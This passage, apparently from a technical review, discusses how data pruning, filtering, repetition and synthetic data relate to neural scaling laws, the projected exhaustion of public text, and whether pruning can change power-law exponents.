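A shared kept set would have to suit models other than the one that ranked it, and *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that one set can suit them all. The paper compares how 1,000 web documents and altered copies of them, including translations, would change a language model's parameters during training. In weaker models, the changes from a document and its copy were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but in stronger models they were consistently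 more alike. A document and its translation may therefore be two useful examples for a small model but closer to one example for a large model.

### When random choice wins

Beating power-law scaling requires keeping small fractions of large data pools, and existing pruning metrics do worst at those fractions. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) try to explain why random selection usually beats score-based pruning when 30% or less of the data remains. Pruning by a score cutoff removes whole regions of the data, and starting with a larger pool doesn't restore them. The model therefore trains on a different distribution from the one it is tested on.

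Scores that use labels can do worse damage by reversing which label is most common in a region. Suppose that 90% of the images in a region are labeled "cat". The other 10% have the largest errors, so a metric such as EL2N ranks them as the hardest. If the cutoff is strict enough, only those are kept, and no images labeled "cat" remain in the region. Ayed and Hayou showed this reversal in a simulation that kept 20% of the data. They also proved that, under mild conditions and for large enough networks, any label-based score has a kept fraction below which extra data cannot remove the damage. Random pruning has no such limit.

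The theorem applies when the same input can have more than one label, so it does not contradict the perceptron theory, where labels are certain. But Ayed and Hayou's tests suggest that uncertain labels are not the only problem. They trained a small network on artificial data and pruned with GraNd, a score closely related to EL2N. When a linear rule determined the labels, pruning beat the power law, given enough data. But pruning to a small fraction of the data worked poorly when the rule was nonlinear, even without label noise.

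On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, selecting examples by any of three scores generally worked worse than selecting them at random when less than about 30% of the data was kept. This could be partly because the datasets are small, since Sorscher et al.'s theory also predicts that keeping hard examples hurts when data is scarce. The scores also came from networks trained for only one or five epochs, although Ayed and Hayou found that waiting until the tenth made little difference.

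Their remedy is to fill part of the kept set with random examples from those that pruning would otherwise discard, and to give these more weight. If 20% of the data is kept and nine-tenths of that goes to the top-scoring examples, each remaining example has a 1 in 41 chance of selection, so each one selected counts 41 times. In simulations, this made pruning two to three times as data-efficient as random choice when a moderate fraction was kept, but random choice still did better when only 10% was kept. On real images the correction helped, but the advantage over random choice was not always significant, and the best split between top-scoring and random examples was hard to find. Ayed and Hayou left open whether corrected scores could beat power-law scaling.

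*Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: scores treat each example separately. Two identical hard images both get high scores, though the second adds almost nothing. The paper's method, InfoMax, looks for a set whose total score is high after subtracting a penalty for each similar pair. One version uses the 2022 prototype metric for the scores. InfoMax can process 12 million examples in 37 minutes, and when 10% of the data was kept, it improved image classification by about 2% over earlier methods.

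### From images to language models

Ganguli and Morcos, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, helped develop SemDeDup in 2023, which removes examples from web-scale datasets if they are close in meaning to others. Morcos also worked on D4, which combined this kind of deduplication with a step to make language-model training text more diverse. In the same year, Marion and colleagues studied pruning by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.3 nats gives a perplexity of about 10.

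According to *PPL-Factory* (2026), Marion and colleagues showed that perplexity works for pruning pre-training data, and Ankner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small model can rank text for a larger one. Using a small model greatly reduces the compute needed for ranking. It is less clear what perplexity measures, because a high value can indicate either rare knowledge or garbled text. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed definition of difficulty.

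Newer results mostly concern fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues used InfoMax to keep 5% of a set of instructions and sample responses, and improved on the previous best selection methods by about 5.5%. The perplexity method in *PPL-Factory* did better than EL2N and several other metrics on language modeling and mathematical reasoning. Both compare selection methods, but a better result at one fraction of the data kept is not enough to tell how error changes as the dataset grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares selection methods across scales, with more than 500 models, but it expresses the gains as compute multipliers, and a constant multiplier would shift the error curve without making it steeper.

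Whether pruning could make the curve steeper depends partly on where the power law comes from. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponent hardly depends on the data, better selection can only reduce the data needed by a constant factor. They also describe another view, in which the loss follows a power law because the data does. On this view, some skills or facts are common, many are rare, and a model learns the common ones first. Pruning changes how often each one appears, so it could also change the exponent.

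Kazdan and colleagues found another reason savings might grow with scale. They measured how close each of 192 million educational web documents was to its nearest neighbor in meaning. In small samples, the typical distance shrank with sample size according to a power law. Beyond about 10 million documents it shrank much faster, so large collections contain more near-duplicates in meaning than one would expect from small ones. Removing them should therefore save a larger share of training as datasets grow, but the researchers did not test this by pruning. Instead, they trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on repeated documents, and found that repetition hardly affected the smallest model but did more harm as models got larger.

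*Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) comes closest to testing the exponent directly. It examines how the variety and relevance of pre-training data shift scaling exponents in particle physics. There appears to be no comparable result for language models trained on pruned text, where the demonstrated gains are savings at particular sizes.

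## What the result means for data shortages and scaling forecasts

The exponential curve in the 2022 theory shows how error falls with the number of examples kept after pruning, not the number collected. This is easy to miss because Sorscher and colleagues suggest in the introduction that adding a few carefully chosen examples could reduce error from 3% to 2%.

### Examples kept and examples gathered

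A rough calculation for the perceptron shows how much larger the pool has to be. When the student's error is e, the angle between its weights and the teacher's is πe. Most of the examples that the two classify differently lie within about πe standard deviations of the teacher's boundary. Distances from the boundary follow a normal distribution, so only a fraction of about 2.5e of a random pool is that close. This is 2.5% at an error of 1%, and 0.25% at an error of 0.1%.

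Under the best pruning, each kept example supplies about 1 nat of information, so a tenfold cut in error takes ln 10, or about 2.3, more kept examples per parameter. Finding them takes about ten times the pool, because the informative band is ten times thinner. For a model with 200 parameters, the numbers are roughly these:

| Test error | Share of the pool near the boundary | Extra examples kept since 10% error | Size of pool |
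|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0 | 800 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 460 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 920 | 80,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 1,380 | 800,000 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates that assume a nearly perfect ranking. The kept set grows by the same amount at each step, but the pool must grow tenfold, as a random sample would without pruning. If the probe learned only from the pool, the student cannot gain more information about the teacher than the pool contained.

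Pruning reduces the compute needed for training, and it also reduces the number of labels needed if the examples can be ranked without them. Needing fewer labels helps with photographs, which people usually have to label, but not with pre-training a language model, where the next token serves as the label. Pruning only removes examples, so it does not by itself make up for a shortage of data.

### The supply of text

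The data wall is the point at which the supply of useful human-made training data stops growing fast enough to sustain scaling. The standard estimate for text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, who put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The calculation has three steps:

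1. Estimate the size of the indexed web. About 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, come to roughly 510 trillion tokens.
2. Remove duplicates and low-quality text. Between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text remains.
3. Allow for repetition. Training on the same text several times can be worth up to five times as much text.

The second step relies partly on a pruning study by Marion and colleagues, who got their best results after discarding half of a dataset they had already filtered and deduplicated. Villalobos and colleagues used this as evidence that much web text is dispensable, and so counted fewer tokens in their forecast.

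Training sets for language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year. If those trends continue, models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Demand grows so fast that a stock ten times larger would delay that date by only about two and a half years. Even if the 20% saving on ImageNet applied to text, and to the data gathered as well as the data kept, it would delay the date by only about three months.

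More recent statements of the argument rest on the same numbers. In October, the Chinese journalist 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, quoted the 2026 International AI Safety Report's warning that limited high-quality text could hold back progress, and still gave 2026–2032 as the period when public text runs out. Yang Hongxia, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, went further in a speech covered in 凤凰网's *杨红霞：Scaling Law未失效，互联网公开数据已耗尽致讨论减少* (2026). She argued that scaling laws still hold, and that people discuss them less because publicly crawlable internet data has already run out. She proposed merging thousands of models, each trained on good local data from its own field.

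The forecast covers only public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines do not index, contains about 3,100 trillion tokens, and that its images and video are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion. It is uncertain how much of this would improve a language model.

### Compute-limited and data-limited training

Whether pruning helps a developer depends on whether compute or data is scarce. In compute-limited training, the developer has more data than they can process, so they benefit from choosing the best of it. If training is data-limited instead, they have enough compute to go through all the data many times, and discarding an example is a loss unless it was redundant or harmful.

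Most evidence for the value of better data comes from compute-limited training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a small training budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Some of the 12-fold gain came from the newer collections' broader crawls and better text extraction rather than from discarding text.

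Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, gave the first clear evidence that the advantage can reverse. They trained models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, on data from a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A widely used filter kept the 10% of pairs that an existing model rated as the best matches. They then compared filtered and unfiltered training at several compute budgets, measured in pairs processed, counting repeats.

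At 128 million pairs processed, the filtered data led by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks, but beyond 450 million the unfiltered data was better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the full pool three or four times. Two other ways of ranking the pairs showed a similar pattern. With one, keeping the top 10–20% gave the best result at 32 million pairs processed, but the order reversed at 640 million.

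Their explanation is that examples lose value with repetition. They describe error as falling with the number of examples n in proportion to n^b, where b is negative, and assume that each repeat brings b closer to zero:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of repeats that halves b. Good data starts with a steeper curve, but a small set of it must be repeated sooner. Eventually, training on a new example of lower quality helps more than repeating a good one. Goyal and colleagues warn that this point might come later with a larger pool, because CLIP-style training compares examples with one another and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size.

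### Training on unfiltered web text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked the same question about language models. They wanted to know the lowest loss that each dataset could give if compute were no object. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, for one or many epochs. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions:

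| Filter | What it discards | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two very common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat too many lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus more under similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The same as RefinedWeb, plus duplicates and text that a classifier rates as low quality | 2.1% |

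The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any filtered version, while a 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing so for four of the five filtered versions. If anything, the test favored the filters, because Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text. But the small sample worked against the strictest filter, which kept only 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or about 14 million.

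Large models also tolerated junk data added on purpose. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with these documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the loss curves crossed. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Strings of random letters, which lack this information, did less harm as models grew.

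The proposed explanation is that a large model has room to handle good and bad text separately, while in a small model they compete for the same parameters. But a model will learn wrong information, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France, if it reads it often enough. When Mohri and colleagues had a language model check web documents related to exam questions in four subjects, documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

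The crossover came later in larger samples. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, the only filter tested at larger scales, after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 tokens processed per parameter and once assuming four epochs. They estimated a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP in both cases. They also estimate that the largest pre-training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

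That projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in dataset size. The two methods' compute estimates agree, but they imply very different training runs. By the usual formula (compute = 6 × parameters × tokens processed), 10³⁰ FLOP would train a 17-trillion-parameter model for about 40 epochs or a 170-trillion-parameter model for four. Duplicates could also matter more at full scale. At the average page length that Villalobos and colleagues use, 10 billion tokens is about 6 million documents, and Kazdan and colleagues found that documents with nearly the same meaning became much more common only beyond about 10 million documents. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion.

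Even if the projection is right, filtering will remain useful for years. Villalobos and colleagues associate the data wall with training runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute at the projected crossover. Somewhat looser filters may become the best choice before the crossover, as Goyal and colleagues found.

These experiments do not directly test the method of Sorscher and colleagues. Quality filters discard text that looks bad, such as pages in other languages, and some of that text contains information found nowhere else. A difficulty ranking discards examples that a model already handles well, which should lose less information. A good enough ranking might therefore keep its advantage for longer than RefinedWeb did. The limit from the perceptron calculation would still apply, since a learner that can make full use of the whole pool has little to gain from seeing less of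 it. Pruning should help most when compute is scarce, whereas at the data wall compute is plentiful and data is scarce.

### Repeated and synthetic data

The simplest way to get more from a limited supply of data is to train on it repeatedly. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 that repetition can make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. The forecast uses five, because reaching the upper end would take an impractical number of epochs. At the historical growth rate of training datasets, a fivefold increase covers a little under two years of growth, which the 2028 date already includes.

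Liu and Gore are more optimistic. They argue that loss falls slowly because the updates to the model shrink as its predictions become more confident, so progress depends on the number of training steps rather than the number of distinct examples. They suggest that a model could keep improving by reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough. In Mohri and colleagues' small samples, however, loss on new text sometimes began to rise again during very long training, even with tuned safeguards against overfitting. Those runs lasted more than 100 epochs, so moderate reuse could still help.

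Another option is to make informative examples instead of searching for them. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier trains on pictures from a text-to-image model. The method works as follows:

1. Generate an initial set of images from the names of the classes, and train the classifier on them.
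2. When accuracy on real validation images stops improving, generate more images, steering the generator toward ones that leave the classifier uncertain.
3. Add the new images to the training set, continue training, and repeat.

This resembles the repeated ranking and retraining that might compensate for an imperfect probe. It also avoids most of the computation needed for a large pool, since the generator is steered directly toward the region near the boundary. Steering makes each image take 1.82 times as long to produce, but generating a large pool and pruning it to reach similar accuracy took about five times as much computation overall.

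On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the method needed 400,000 images to match the best accuracy from 3 million images generated in advance, a 7.5-fold saving. On the full 1,000 classes, 640,000 images did better than 13 million, a 20-fold saving. Both figures compare one kind of synthetic data with another. Real photographs were still far better:

| Training data, 1,000 classes | Number of images | Accuracy on real ImageNet photographs |
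|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.3 million | 82.6% |
| Synthetic, generated in advance | 64 million | 54.0% |
| Synthetic, deliberate practice | 9.1 million | 55.1% |

The synthetic images did beat real ones on two test sets of drawings and other unusual renderings. Steering the generator too strongly toward difficult images lowered accuracy, probably because it began to produce misleading outliers. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also found that the set of images that are hard for a classifier changes during training, which is a disadvantage for any method that ranks a dataset only once.

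Of these methods, deliberate practice comes closest to applying the 2022 idea to a shortage of data, but it still needed a large collection of real images to train its generator. For text, companies now sell examples made to order. 姚 says that Snorkel AI, a data supplier, has experts set the standards, uses programs to apply them in bulk, and adds synthetic material under supervision. If experts can write examples that target a model's mistakes, the number of examples to gather could grow as slowly as the kept set does in the theory, though each would cost far more than a crawled web page.

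### Whether the exponent can change

The other argument about AI progress is that power-law scaling guarantees diminishing returns. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) lists among the report's findings that scaling is hitting limits. The compute required does rise steeply along a power law. Liu and Gore derive an exponent of one third for data and for model size, and these combine into an exponent of one sixth for compute. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute.

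Sorscher and colleagues point out, however, that a small drop in loss can bring a large improvement on practical tasks. A power law also describes measurements made with a particular way of choosing data, usually random sampling. In the perceptron, choosing data differently can give a different curve. The dispute is over whether the same could happen in large language models.

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, derive the exponent from how data is sampled. They treat a task as a long list of separate patterns, where the k-th most common appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−a), and a is greater than 1. A model learns a pattern once it has seen it. A random sample of D examples covers roughly the D^(1/a) most common patterns, and the rest make up the reducible loss, so

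reducible loss ∝ D^(−(a − 1)/a)

With a = 1.5, the exponent is one third. The formula closely matched simulations with artificial data. Zou and colleagues suggest that pruning could raise the exponent, but leave this to future work.

Their model also gives a rough limit on what pruning could achieve. If a perfect selector keeps exactly one example of each pattern, starting with the most common, then D kept examples cover D patterns and the loss falls as D^(−(a − 1)). With a = 1.5, pruning raises the exponent from one third to one half, so halving the loss takes four times as many kept examples instead of eight. The loss still follows a power law because each rare pattern needs its own example. The pool from which examples are selected must still grow eightfold, as it would without pruning. The perceptron can do better because all its examples carry information about a single boundary.

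Liu and Gore take the opposing view that data mainly changes the coefficient of the power law. When they let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, it was between 0.31 and 0.37. They present their view as a hypothesis and allow that other kinds of training might have different exponents.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on real text and on progressively simpler imitations of it, down to text in which each word depends only on the one before. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, although the model-size exponent changed. But when they trained on random walks over a graph, it was about 0.75. The data exponent may therefore be similar across many kinds of language but not across all tasks. Neither they nor Liu and Gore varied how examples were selected from a pool, so their results do not rule out a steeper curve for pruned data.

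Even if the exponent is fixed, lowering the coefficient could save a lot of compute. With a compute exponent of one sixth, a 10% lower coefficient cuts the compute needed to reach a given reducible loss by almost half, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. Halving the reducible loss would still take 64 times the compute.
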